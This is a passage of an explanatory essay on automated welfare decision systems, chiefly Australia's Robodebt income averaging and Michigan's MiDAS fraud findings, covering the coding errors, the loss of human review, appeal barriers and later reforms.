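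A later class action extended the result to other recipients. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved a settlement and declared a debt of this kind invalid if the person's payment depended on fortnightly income and the department had assumed that she earned more in a fortnight than she reported. The department must also have based that assumption only on averaged tax data, without evidence that her pay was constant. The declaration does not prohibit averaging altogether. If payslips had shown that Owen earned exactly $1,000 every fortnight, the department could have relied on them.

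The program did not check for evidence of steady pay. A programmer could have added one in an afternoon, but so few recipients had steady incomes that the check would have stopped most of the debts based on averaged income and eliminated most of the expected savings.

The department's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the Act. In 2017, an in-house lawyer advised that the department could act on averaged income "as a last resort" when a recipient had been given the chance to provide information and had not done so. The advice cited no statute or case. An agency can't leave every overpayment alone because someone ignores its letters, but a failure to reply is not evidence of what that person earned in April 2012.

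Victoria Legal Aid also argued that the Act permits officials to spread income over longer periods in a few specific situations, which suggests that Parliament did not mean to permit this everywhere. It added that officials had no need to guess, because the Act gives them the power to obtain accurate records. Both arguments seem right, but because the government conceded, no court had to decide them in a contested hearing.

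### Debts, people and repayments

According to Murphy, the government unlawfully asserted at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) quotes slightly lower totals from the Royal Commission, with $1.751 billion written off and $746 million repaid. The class action had about 648,000 members because it included some 202,000 people whose debts did not depend on averaging and were mostly based on payslips and bank statements. This is one reason some published counts of those affected are much higher than 433,000.

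The government agreed to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had collected. The settlement the court approved in 2021 added $112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. The 202,000 received nothing from the settlement.

The claimants later appealed against that settlement, using evidence that emerged at the Royal Commission. In September 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced that the government would pay a further $475 million in compensation (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The $475 million does not include legal costs of $13.5 million or administration costs of up to $60 million. The law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027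 and, from mid-2028, to start paying people who chose an individual assessment.

RNZ (2025) put the total cost of repayment and compensation at $2.4 billion. That figure appears to include debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them, since the refunds and the two settlements add up to only about $1.34 billion.

### Coding errors in Colorado and Arkansas

Robodebt's software did what the department wanted, but Colorado's benefits software departed from the law without anyone having decided that it should. The state introduced a new computer system for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits in 2004, and Citron (2008) found in *Technological Due Process* that programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules in it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another made caseworkers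 ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required.

Citron, a law professor, argues that such errors amount to making new policy. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing a benefit rule. When a programmer changes a rule by mistake, the agency applies the new version to everyone without taking these steps, and officials may not know that the rule has changed.

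Arkansas's home-care program sorted people into groups by their conditions and abilities and gave each group a set number of hours of care. Lecher reported that the vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. These errors were discovered during a lawsuit over the cuts.

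Agencies need a different check for each of these failures. A programmer who knew no law could have found the Arkansas omissions by comparing the software with the published algorithm. Finding the errors in Colorado required someone to compare the rules with the statutes, one at a time. In Australia, lawyers had already made that comparison, but no official was willing to stop the scheme because of it.

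### Experiments on encoding law

Researchers have tested how well people translate law into code, and the results are poor even for short provisions.

In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) developed a way to find errors from outside an agency. They looked at online screening tools, which tell American households whether they are likely to qualify for a benefit before they fill in the full application. A wrong answer can discourage a household from applying, and it leaves no official decision to appeal.

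For their audit, the researchers first generated test households modelled on census data. A script then entered each household into the screening tool and recorded the answer. The researchers also wrote their own code for the official eligibility guidelines, ran the same households through it, and looked for households on which the two programs disagreed. When they tried this on a real tool, they found major errors, each with example households that anyone could use to reproduce it. The method can still miss errors, because the auditors' code is also a translation of the guidelines. If they misread a guideline in the same way as the tool's programmers, the two programs will agree.

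Programmers can translate the same law into very different software. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and the same data on a car's speed during a commute of about an hour. Each programmer independently wrote a program to issue tickets. Speed limits are among the clearest laws, yet some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers disagreed about matters that the limit leaves open, such as how much tolerance to allow and when one offence ends and the next begins. One group worked from a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their programs differed less but still did not all give the same results.

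Benefit law has many gaps of the same sort. A waiter may work a shift in one fortnight and be paid in the next, and under the Australian Act the income counts in the earlier fortnight. If the payroll file has only the payment date, a programmer who uses it will put the income in the wrong fortnight, possibly without realising there was anything to decide.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik, Banovic and colleagues (2024) tested whether legal experts help programmers turn law into software by watching fifteen teams work from a bankruptcy statute. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Most of the resulting tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to apply harsher standards than the statute did. The participants did not notice these errors. The mixed teams had the same problems, and their members often misunderstood one another.

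The study was mainly qualitative and had too few teams to show how much difference a lawyer makes on average. Agencies also have testers and far more time than the participants had. The direction of the errors is still worrying, because software that is too harsh saves an agency money, and the agency learns of the mistake only if claimants complain. If programmers' mistakes favored claimants just as often, the agency would lose money on some of them and have a reason to investigate.

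Legal training does not remove the differences either. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins, Governatori and colleagues, 2023), legally trained participants separately encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act, and their first versions differed. Checks for correct and consistent use of the coding language made the versions considerably more similar but did not settle what the provisions meant. Some ambiguities needed a separate legal review, and others could not be resolved in advance because they depended on the facts of a future case.

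Together, the traffic and bankruptcy studies tentatively suggest that legal advice helps more when lawyers put it in a written specification than when they give it in conversation, though the two tasks were very different. Several independent translations of the law into code would be a more reliable safeguard, because wherever they disagree, someone can ask a lawyer which is right before the software affects anyone.

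### Publishing law as code

Some governments have experimented with a more ambitious remedy known as rules as code. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), describes it as publishing an official version of government rules that computers can use. Ideally, lawyers, policy officials and programmers would draft the text and the code at the same time. They could then test a draft benefit rule on example families to find contradictions or people it had left out. Agencies and charities would no longer each have to write their own coded version of the rules.

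There is some evidence that careful encoding finds mistakes. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for legislation. Programmers write each piece of code next to the legal text it implements, so a lawyer can check them side by side. As in legal drafting, the general rule comes first and its exceptions follow, whereas a conventional program scatters exceptions through a long series of conditions. When the researchers used the language to encode French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

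Publishing code also lets people with no stake in it examine it. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Fifteen years earlier, Citron had called for agencies to release their source code. Outsiders reading the code would have had a good chance of spotting Colorado's unauthorised asset limits, because the limits appeared nowhere in the law.

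Robodebt is a harder case for advocates of publishing code, because the government knew the objections to its formula and kept using it until late 2019. By December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced wrong debts. By the end of May 2017, about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaged tax data as the basis for a debt. Publication might have made a difference earlier, because anyone with the code could have spotted a false statement in the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015. The proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

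The main objection to rules as code is that encoding fixes one interpretation of the law. *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, 2021) supports coded models of legislation, but argues that any such model is somebody's interpretation and that Parliament should not give it the force of law. Under the constitution, courts decide what a statute means, often in cases that the drafters had not imagined. If the code were the law, a judge would have nothing to compare it with. An official version could have a similar effect even without legal force, because staff and claimants might assume that its answer was correct.

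This argument counts strongly against giving code legal authority but only weakly against publishing it. An agency that automates benefits has to choose an interpretation, and that choice is no less fixed when the code is private. Publishing the code lets claimants see which interpretation the agency chose. It is safer for the statute to prevail whenever it conflicts with the code, and for the agency to have a legal duty to correct its software when a tribunal rejects its interpretation. Australia had no such duty, so recipients could win at the tribunal while the agency kept applying the same formula to everyone else.

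Some parts of benefit law are also much better suited to code than others. The legislature has set fixed numbers for the free area and the taper, so an agency loses nothing by publishing them as a formula. But whether there is enough evidence that Owen earned $1,000 in a particular fortnight depends on the facts of his case, and a program can at most require an official to decide this before the agency issues a debt.

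## Removing human checks and multiplying a single error

Australia's welfare department sometimes averaged people's incomes before Robodebt. One of MiDAS's vendors argued that Michigan's unemployment agency was also treating unanswered questionnaires as fraud before the vendor became involved, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022). Automation let both agencies apply an old shortcut to far more people before anyone intervened.

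A simple formula describes the damage:

wrong decisions = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until someone stops the system

Staff capacity used to limit the number of decisions. *The Robodebt Scandal* (Colquhoun, 2023) quotes a media release of 23 November 2016 in which Alan Tudge, then Australia's minister for human services, praised a new online system that was starting 20,000 compliance interventions a week, "a jump from 20,000 a year". At an assumed error rate of 5%, that increase raises the number of wrong cases from 1,000 to 52,000 a year. If complaints take ten weeks to reach someone who can stop the work, the old process makes about 190 mistakes in that time and the new one 10,000.

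These figures are not an estimate of false debts, because an intervention began with a query about a discrepancy and some queries ended without a debt. The department probably didn't keep up the minister's pace for long, since at that rate it would have taken only 35 weeks to reach the roughly 700,000 people who received notices over the life of the scheme.

The error rate also tends to rise with volume, although the formula holds it fixed. The department's officers had reviewed only the most promising 20,000 files a year. An agency that pursues every discrepancy takes in weaker cases, which lowers the base rate of real overpayments and therefore precision. Automation also made old records worth searching. Robodebt drew on a one-off transfer of five years of tax data, according to Colquhoun, and MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years.

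### Why a second look stops working

Suppose a caseworker makes a mistake in 5% of cases, and a colleague with the same error rate then decides each case afresh. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). More generally, the error rate after the second decision is *e* × *c*, where *e* is the original error rate and *c* is the chance that the colleague repeats a given mistake. The table assumes that the colleague corrects every mistake she does not repeat.

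| Second decision | *c* | Errors left | Wrong cases out of 1,040,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent caseworker | 5% | 0.25% | 2,600 |
| Caseworker trained on the same manual | 40% (assumed) | 2% | 20,800 |
| The same rule, run again | 100% | 5% | 52,000 |

Real caseworkers are somewhere in the middle, because they share manuals, managers and assumptions. A rule engine is in the last row. Its errors are correlated, which also changes who is affected by them. Human slips affect all sorts of claimants, while a 5% error rate from a rule can mean the rule is wrong about everyone in one small group and right about everyone else. Ruth, whose café closed partway through the quarter, would get the same false debt however often the agency ran her case.

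An agency can at least correct shared errors together once it admits them. When Michigan re-examined its fraud findings under a legal settlement, examiners overturned every one that rested on a claimant's failure to reply. Thousands of unrelated mistakes by caseworkers would have been much harder to find.

### How MiDAS turned a wage report into fraud

MiDAS went live on 1 October 2013. Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the system got from a discrepancy to a finding of fraud.

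The software matched claims to employers' quarterly wage reports by Social Security number. The agency asked employers to break wages down over the 13 weeks of the quarter. If an employer did not, MiDAS used income averaging, which the agency called income spreading. It then flagged possible fraud if the claimant had drawn benefits during the quarter. Employers could also start a case by disputing a claim, for example by reporting that the worker had quit.

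MiDAS next issued a questionnaire with two questions: whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and why she believed she was entitled to them. The second question had eight possible answers, three of which led to a finding of intentional fraud even if she had answered "no" to the first. Those three were that she had needed the money, that someone else had reported for her, and that someone else had filed her claim. Failing to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, also led to a finding of fraud. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire, which was part of the agency's problem with defective notices.

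According to the court, MiDAS "had no programming that permitted it to determine" whether anyone had deliberately misled the agency. The law required intent, but the logic trees used an answer, or a missing answer, in its place.

MiDAS imposed penalties automatically. On a first finding, the claimant had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of twice that amount if it was under $500, or four times if it was $500 or more, with interest at 1% a month. If income spreading gave Ruth a false overpayment of $2,400, her penalty would be $9,600, and she would owe $12,000 before interest. One plaintiff in the lawsuit received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. MiDAS charged her $4,706 for overpaid benefits and a penalty of $18,824. She disputed the flag in the lawsuit, although she had admitted fraud in an earlier settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

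Some errors came from missing data. MiDAS could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate filing system, so claimants who faxed or posted their answers could look as if they had not replied. A Detroit Free Press investigation, carried by Government Technology, found several such cases in the decisions of administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency. It also found that the agency had lost or corrupted some records when it moved them from its old mainframe.

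#### Taking caseworkers out

CSG Government Solutions, which advised on the project and helped manage it, recommended that the agency reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. CSG also proposed prorating wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. But according to the court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, CSG suggested that the software should recommend a decision for an examiner to review. The agency instead let MiDAS issue findings by itself, usually at night.

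The number of fraud cases rose as expected. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the claimants, writes in her case study *Automated Stategraft* that MiDAS produced more fraud cases in two years than the agency had processed in either of the two previous decades. She also writes that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after the launch. Michigan Public put the fund at about $155 million by late 2016.

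#### Twenty-two months

The third term in the formula is the time until someone stops the system, which was about 96 weeks in Michigan. One of the first clear warnings came on 29 April 2014, 30 weeks after the launch, when an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a glitch in MiDAS. If the agency had switched off automatic findings that day, it would have avoided about 70% of them, assuming it made them at a steady pace.

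Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he recommended against using the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, had the automatic findings turned off in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, but she still did not accept that the findings were unlawful. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a federal labour official warned her in September that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, and she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November, the U.S. Department of Labor formally found that the practice violated federal law.

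Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Carr reports that a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. In the federal lawsuit, the district court refused to let the claimants sue as one class because MiDAS had several faults, including income spreading, missing questionnaires and confusing notices, and each had affected different people. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were entitled to judgment because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

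### Reconciling the Michigan figures

Published counts of MiDAS's victims range from 20,000 to over 60,000. Most of the difference comes from confusing cases with people, and accusations with false accusations. One person could have several cases, because the system could issue a separate fraud finding for each reason it found them ineligible.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | Fraud findings that the state reversed in its first review (20,965), often described as people |
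| 40,000 | People in the roughly 50,000 cases under review in May 2017, whether or not the finding was right |
| 53,633 | Fraud cases that the state attributed to the system in late 2016 |
| Over 60,000 | Probably the 62,784 cases in the state's final review, in which nobody had appealed |
| 67,740 | People on the list that the state gave the federal court, though the number fits cases better |

The last row looks like a mislabelled count of cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports 62,784 cases without an appeal and 4,955 already resolved through appeals. The total, 67,739, is one short of the court's figure, but the agency says these cases involved only 49,910 people.

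The 93% figure comes from the first review, which reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer alone had made these findings. In January 2017, the agency announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that it was extending the review to the remaining cases, in which staff had been involved. The final results came out that August.

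| Review | Findings reviewed | Who made them | Reversed |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| First, 2016 | 22,427 | Computer alone | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | Computer and staff | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | Computer alone | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | Computer and staff | 44% |

The state reversed 43,928 findings in all, just under 70% of those in the final review, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Kohl combines "over 60,000" determinations with the 93% error rate, which would imply at least 12,000 more false findings than the state reversed. The AI Incident Database's *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* page puts the number of falsely accused people at 34,000. But 85% of 40,195 cases is about 34,000, so this figure, too, seems to be a number of cases reported as a number of people.

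A reversal means that the agency could not support its finding of fraud, but it does not always mean that the claimant was innocent or was owed the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Others owed nothing. In the interim review of findings with staff involvement, 72% of reversals involved wages averaged over the quarter. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not, so some of those claimants may have been working while they drew benefits.

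The gap between the 85% and 44% reversal rates suggests that staff made the findings better, but nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and the cases that went to an investigator may have had stronger evidence. The reviewers also overturned every finding based on a missing reply, which probably raised the rate for the computer more than the rate for staff. Even the 44% rate is terrible for accusations of fraud.

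### Whether vendors added more than rules

FAST Enterprises configured MiDAS with logic trees it received from the agency, and witnesses testified that only the agency controlled the trees. The court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the vendors insisted that it used no artificial intelligence.

A third vendor, the analytics company SAS, complicates this account. The state hired SAS in December 2012 to build a separate Enterprise Fraud Detection System. Route Fifty's *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013) reported that the system would analyse data from the unemployment agency and others. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* recounts that, under the contract, SAS's results on unemployment fraud would feed into MiDAS. The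 Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *Contract Change Notice* (2017) confirms that unemployment insurance was one of the first two parts of the SAS system. It also mentions predictive modelling, but in a part that dealt with payments to Medicaid providers.

SAS's software may therefore have used statistics to flag some unemployment claims, though these records don't establish that it did. In the court's account of the agency's fraud findings, a simple comparison of wages and benefits could flag a claim, and every later step followed fixed rules. Better flagging would not have changed how the logic trees handled an unanswered questionnaire.

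### Putting a person back in

Michigan's files show that "staff involvement" in a decision can mean very little, which weakens the obvious remedy of having someone check each one. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but the court found that they used the same logic trees as the software, so *c* in the earlier table stayed close to 100% for any caseworker who followed the trees. In one case, an employee typed in a claimant's old answers and opened a file, and an automatic process closed it about four hours later. Another employee swore that she had decided the case. In a second case, a witness for the agency attributed the findings to an examiner, although according to the log the last steps ran automatically, seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

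The agency's own figures on how often people took part are inconsistent. In its final review, the agency classed 64% of the unappealed findings as made by the computer alone, but the court cites an agency estimate that only 14.8% of all findings potentially came from auto-adjudication. The two figures must be based on different definitions. An agency can report very little automation if it counts any click by an employee as human involvement.

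Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert its users to events, they missed more of them than the volunteers working without it. They also sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this and later research, and concluded that the bias affects both experts and novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

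Most of that research concerns cockpits and control rooms, and the evidence from public administration is less clear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is some evidence that officials do not trust computers more than people. But an official who defers equally to both will still let a wrong recommendation through, and a program can make far more wrong recommendations than a colleague can.

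Workload matters at least as much as psychology. At half an hour each, a million cases take 500,000 hours, a year's work for more than 300 full-time staff. At two minutes each, about 20 people could do it, but they would only have time to read the screen and press a button. An agency that automated to save money will be tempted by the second option. CSG's proposed design for Michigan would have added another pressure, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it.

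A human check is much more useful when the reviewer gets evidence that the program did not have. In 15% of the reversals in Michigan's interim review, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In Ruth's case, a reviewer could settle the matter with one call to the café, but not by rereading the same prorated wages, however carefully. Agencies could also test their reviewers by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. If reviewers approve nearly all of these cases, decisions are still effectively automated, even though the agency is paying reviewers.

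#### Discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how automation changed official decision-making, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials once met citizens and used their own judgement. Later they filled in screens that guided most of the decision. Eventually the software handled routine cases from start to finish, and people designed the system, maintained it and answered queries. Discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who turned law into software, who made each choice once and applied it to everyone.

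Replacing caseworkers' judgement with rules has real benefits, because caseworkers can be arbitrary or prejudiced and a rule treats like cases alike. In Michigan, though, the crucial judgement was that a claimant who reported that someone else had filed her claim must have intended fraud. The people who approved the logic trees made this judgement in advance, without knowing anything about her, and no caseworker had to defend it in an individual case. A reviewer who has to follow the trees at the end of the process cannot undo that judgement, so someone with the authority to reject a rule also needs to check the rules at the design stage. Geskey's testimony suggests that giving advice was not enough.

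### Travel records and child benefit

In the UK, child benefit normally stops if a parent is abroad for more than eight weeks. In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, began matching claims against Home Office travel records on a large scale. If the records contained a departure but no return, HMRC treated this as a sign that the family had emigrated.

Travel records are a poor guide to where people live. Some parents from Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, and nobody routinely records journeys across the Irish land border. Every family that travelled this way could trigger the same error. HMRC suspended payments before asking parents to show that they still lived in the UK.

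The government said an earlier pilot had stopped payments to about 2,600 people and saved £17 million. The expanded programme suspended payments to about 23,500 claimants, roughly nine times as many. Some of these suspensions were correct, but even at an error rate of 10%, about 2,350 families would have lost money they were due.

After press reports in autumn 2025, HMRC apologised and promised to check its own payroll tax records for signs of UK employment before suspending anyone's payments. This is a better remedy than having an official recheck the travel record, because the payroll data, which HMRC already held, can contradict that record. The check won't help parents without a job, who will still depend on HMRC contacting them before it stops their payments.

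### The same mechanism with learned models

According to Colquhoun, the Australian government had hoped to use AI to analyse the data for Robodebt, but Data61, part of the national science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough. If the department had used a learned model to issue debts without review, the formula at the start of this section would have applied unchanged. One model would have decided every case, and it would normally have given the same score to the same data each time. If the model overestimated the earnings of people who work irregular shifts, a great many of them would have been affected.

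MiDAS's logic trees could only output fraud or no fraud, whereas a learned model can output a score that reflects its uncertainty. An agency could use this as a safeguard by acting on scores near 0 or 1 and sending those in the middle to staff. The safeguard fails when the model is confidently wrong, because no caseworker would review a claimant mistakenly scored at 0.95. A second model may not help much either. If developers train it on the same past cases, it is likely to repeat many of the first model's mistakes, which keeps *c* high. Repeated runs of a language model can also share an error, even if their wording differs, for much the same reason.

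Errors in a learned model are also harder to find and undo. Lawyers could read Michigan's logic trees and see that a missing reply led to a finding of fraud. Once the state accepted that this was wrong, it could search its files for everyone affected. A gradient-boosted model might make errors about people with a certain combination of age, job history and payment dates that nobody has thought to look for. Retraining it could fix those cases but introduce errors in others. To find out whom such a model has harmed, the agency would have to take a random sample of the model's decisions, including those where it flagged nothing. Staff would then have to establish the facts of each case from evidence the model never used.

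## Notice, burden of proof and appeal

If nobody inside an agency catches a mistake, it stands unless the person it affects gets it corrected. People drop out at every step of that process. The notice has to reach them, they have to understand it and reply in time with evidence, and someone independent has to decide in their favour.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The notice arrives | 70% | 700 |
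| The recipient understands that she can dispute it | 60% | 420 |
| She appeals in time, with evidence | 50% | 210 |
| The appeal succeeds | 80% | 168 |

The agency corrects 168 debts and the other 832 stand, even though four in five appeals succeed. A tribunal that made no mistakes would correct only 42 more, while doubling the number of appeals would correct another 168. The agency may not notice the problem, because an official who treats silence as agreement will conclude that 83% of the notices were right.

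The agency's response to a lost appeal matters more than any of these percentages. If it re-examines every case it decided in the same way, one appeal can clear all 1,000 debts.

### Deadlines in Michigan

MiDAS reviewed years of old claims, and according to Kohl, many of the people it accused had not dealt with Michigan's unemployment agency for six years or more. People who had long since found work had little reason to check their old online benefits accounts, so they could easily miss the ten-day deadline for a questionnaire sent there. Questionnaires sent by mail did not help people who had moved.

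The agency also sent fraud decisions to out-of-date addresses, so many people never received those either. Kohl writes that a decision became final if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, even if she had never received it, and that nobody would then hear the merits of her case. In 2024 the agency was still garnishing some of these people's wages. Lawyers have developed arguments for reopening such cases, but few people who have lost their jobs can afford a lawyer.

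Notices did not always help the people who received them. According to the broadcaster FOX 17, Michigan's Auditor General reported in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people and make it clearer that their benefits were in question. The Auditor General also called on the agency to gather better information before making a finding.

Appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud cases in the agency's final count. The agency later reversed nearly 44,000 others that no one had appealed. Successful appeals did little for other claimants, since the automatic findings continued for more than a year after a judge blamed MiDAS for a false finding.

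### Who has to prove the debt

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. In practice, Robodebt moved this burden from Australia's welfare department to the recipient. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts this reversal as a legal fault of the scheme, separate from its use of income averaging.

The department's letters directed people to an online system, which could ask them to divide their past earnings into fortnights, contact former employers or find old payslips, according to BTW Media. If they did not, the department averaged their earnings. Some of these earnings were several years old, and someone in Ruth's position would have needed payslips from a café that had closed.

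Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the accuracy of the data. Suppose 1,000 people with a discrepancy owe nothing, and 400 of them can still find their payslips. If the agency presumes a debt until the person disproves it, it will issue 600 false debts. If it presumes no debt, it will issue none, but it will miss some real overpayments unless it investigates.

The department could get pay records from employers, as it did within a week in Deanna Amato's case, whereas few former employees could compel a café to search its files. There is a reasonable case for asking recipients first, since they know where they worked and a claimant who hid her wages should not escape repayment by ignoring a letter. But when a recipient does not reply, an agency with the power to get these records can write to the employer instead of presuming a debt.

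Many recipients also could not tell what they were supposed to disprove. The department's debt-calculation programs produced print-outs that were full of acronyms and designed for the staff who entered the data, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023). Carney notes that even the lawyers who took Robodebt to the Federal Court did not know exactly how it worked. Internal reviewers had little time and often focused on basic mistakes, such as wrongly recording someone as part of a couple. In a Swedish student welfare programme, by contrast, case officers explained income discrepancies and let students correct wrong information on the spot.

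### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Even a recipient who understood her debt had to go through two internal reviews before she could reach an independent tribunal, although the law required only one. The department allows itself 49 days for an internal review and sometimes takes much longer. The tribunal could review only final decisions, and Carney reports that the department deliberately refused or delayed making them. People without a final decision had to keep arguing with the department or give up.

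Carney calculates that one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, or about 400 of the 794,000 debts he counts as unfounded. If we count only the 433,000 people whose debts the Federal Court found to rest on averaging, the rate is still about one case for every 1,100 people. The department had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so someone had to find them by searching the files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. Nobody could do the same for internal reviews, and the number of people who gave up at that stage remains unknown.

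People who reached the tribunal had a good chance of winning. About 210 rulings at its first tier went against the scheme, but the hearings took place in private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. The government never appealed to the second tier, where the hearing and the ruling would have been public. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, says this was deliberate, because a defeat there would have obliged the department to apply the ruling to everyone.

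If the 210 debts were of average size, about $4,070 a person, accepting every defeat without appealing cost the department less than $1 million, while the unlawful debts totalled $1.76 billion.

Welfare officials had long complained that tribunal decisions were inconsistent, and they often treated a ruling as applying only to the case it decided. Many appeals do depend on one person's circumstances, but that is a poor reason to disregard some 210 rulings against the same scheme, especially when the cases involved the same faulty method of calculation.

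### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made several recommendations that address these failures. The table shows where five of them stood in 2026.

| Recommendation | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1 | A consistent legal framework for automated government services. Where agencies automate decisions, a clear path to review, plain-language explanations online, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts | Not implemented, though the government promised a framework in July 2026 |
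| 20.1 | Services Australia to identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal and policy issues and bring them to senior officials | Probably implemented |
| 20.2 | Training for its lawyers on appeals, fair conduct in litigation and due regard for tribunal decisions | Probably implemented |
| 20.3 | The Department of Social Services to identify all significant tribunal decisions and bring them to its secretary, the department's most senior official | Implemented |
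| 20.4 | The new tribunal to publish first-tier social security decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications | Implemented |

The statuses for 20.3 and 20.4 come from the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), which listed the other three as ongoing. HR Career reported that Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, said Services Australia had implemented 25 of its 26 recommendations. The Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* includes both 20.1 and 20.2 in the agency's list, so at most one of them was outstanding. By 2026 Carney was describing the automation framework as the remaining recommendation. These are mostly the government's own assessments, and they show that officials took a step but not whether it works.

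The government has been slow to act on Recommendation 17.1. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports that public consultation on a framework closed in January 2025. In May 2026, the department still described the framework as under consideration. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to enact 17.1 and a related recommendation for an auditing body. In July 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework. Carney thinks that promise has too little detail to justify much optimism, and he criticises the earlier consultation paper for neglecting enforcement.

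The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. It can publish anonymised reasons for its decisions, and it must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems. It can also refer these problems to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that the government revived. An agency then has three months to report what it has done. By the end of July 2025 the tribunal had published 104 social security decisions from its two tiers. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June, though most of these probably raised no new point of law.

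An early test went fairly well, and drew a much better response than Robodebt's critics got. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department paused recovery of debts with the same problem, and the new tribunal made the issue its first referral, although the Council decided not to hold an inquiry.

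But the tribunal can refer only the problems that reach it. It did not detect the unlawful automatic cancellations of jobseekers' payments that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2025. Social security hearings at the second tier are no longer public, so outsiders depend on what the tribunal chooses to publish.

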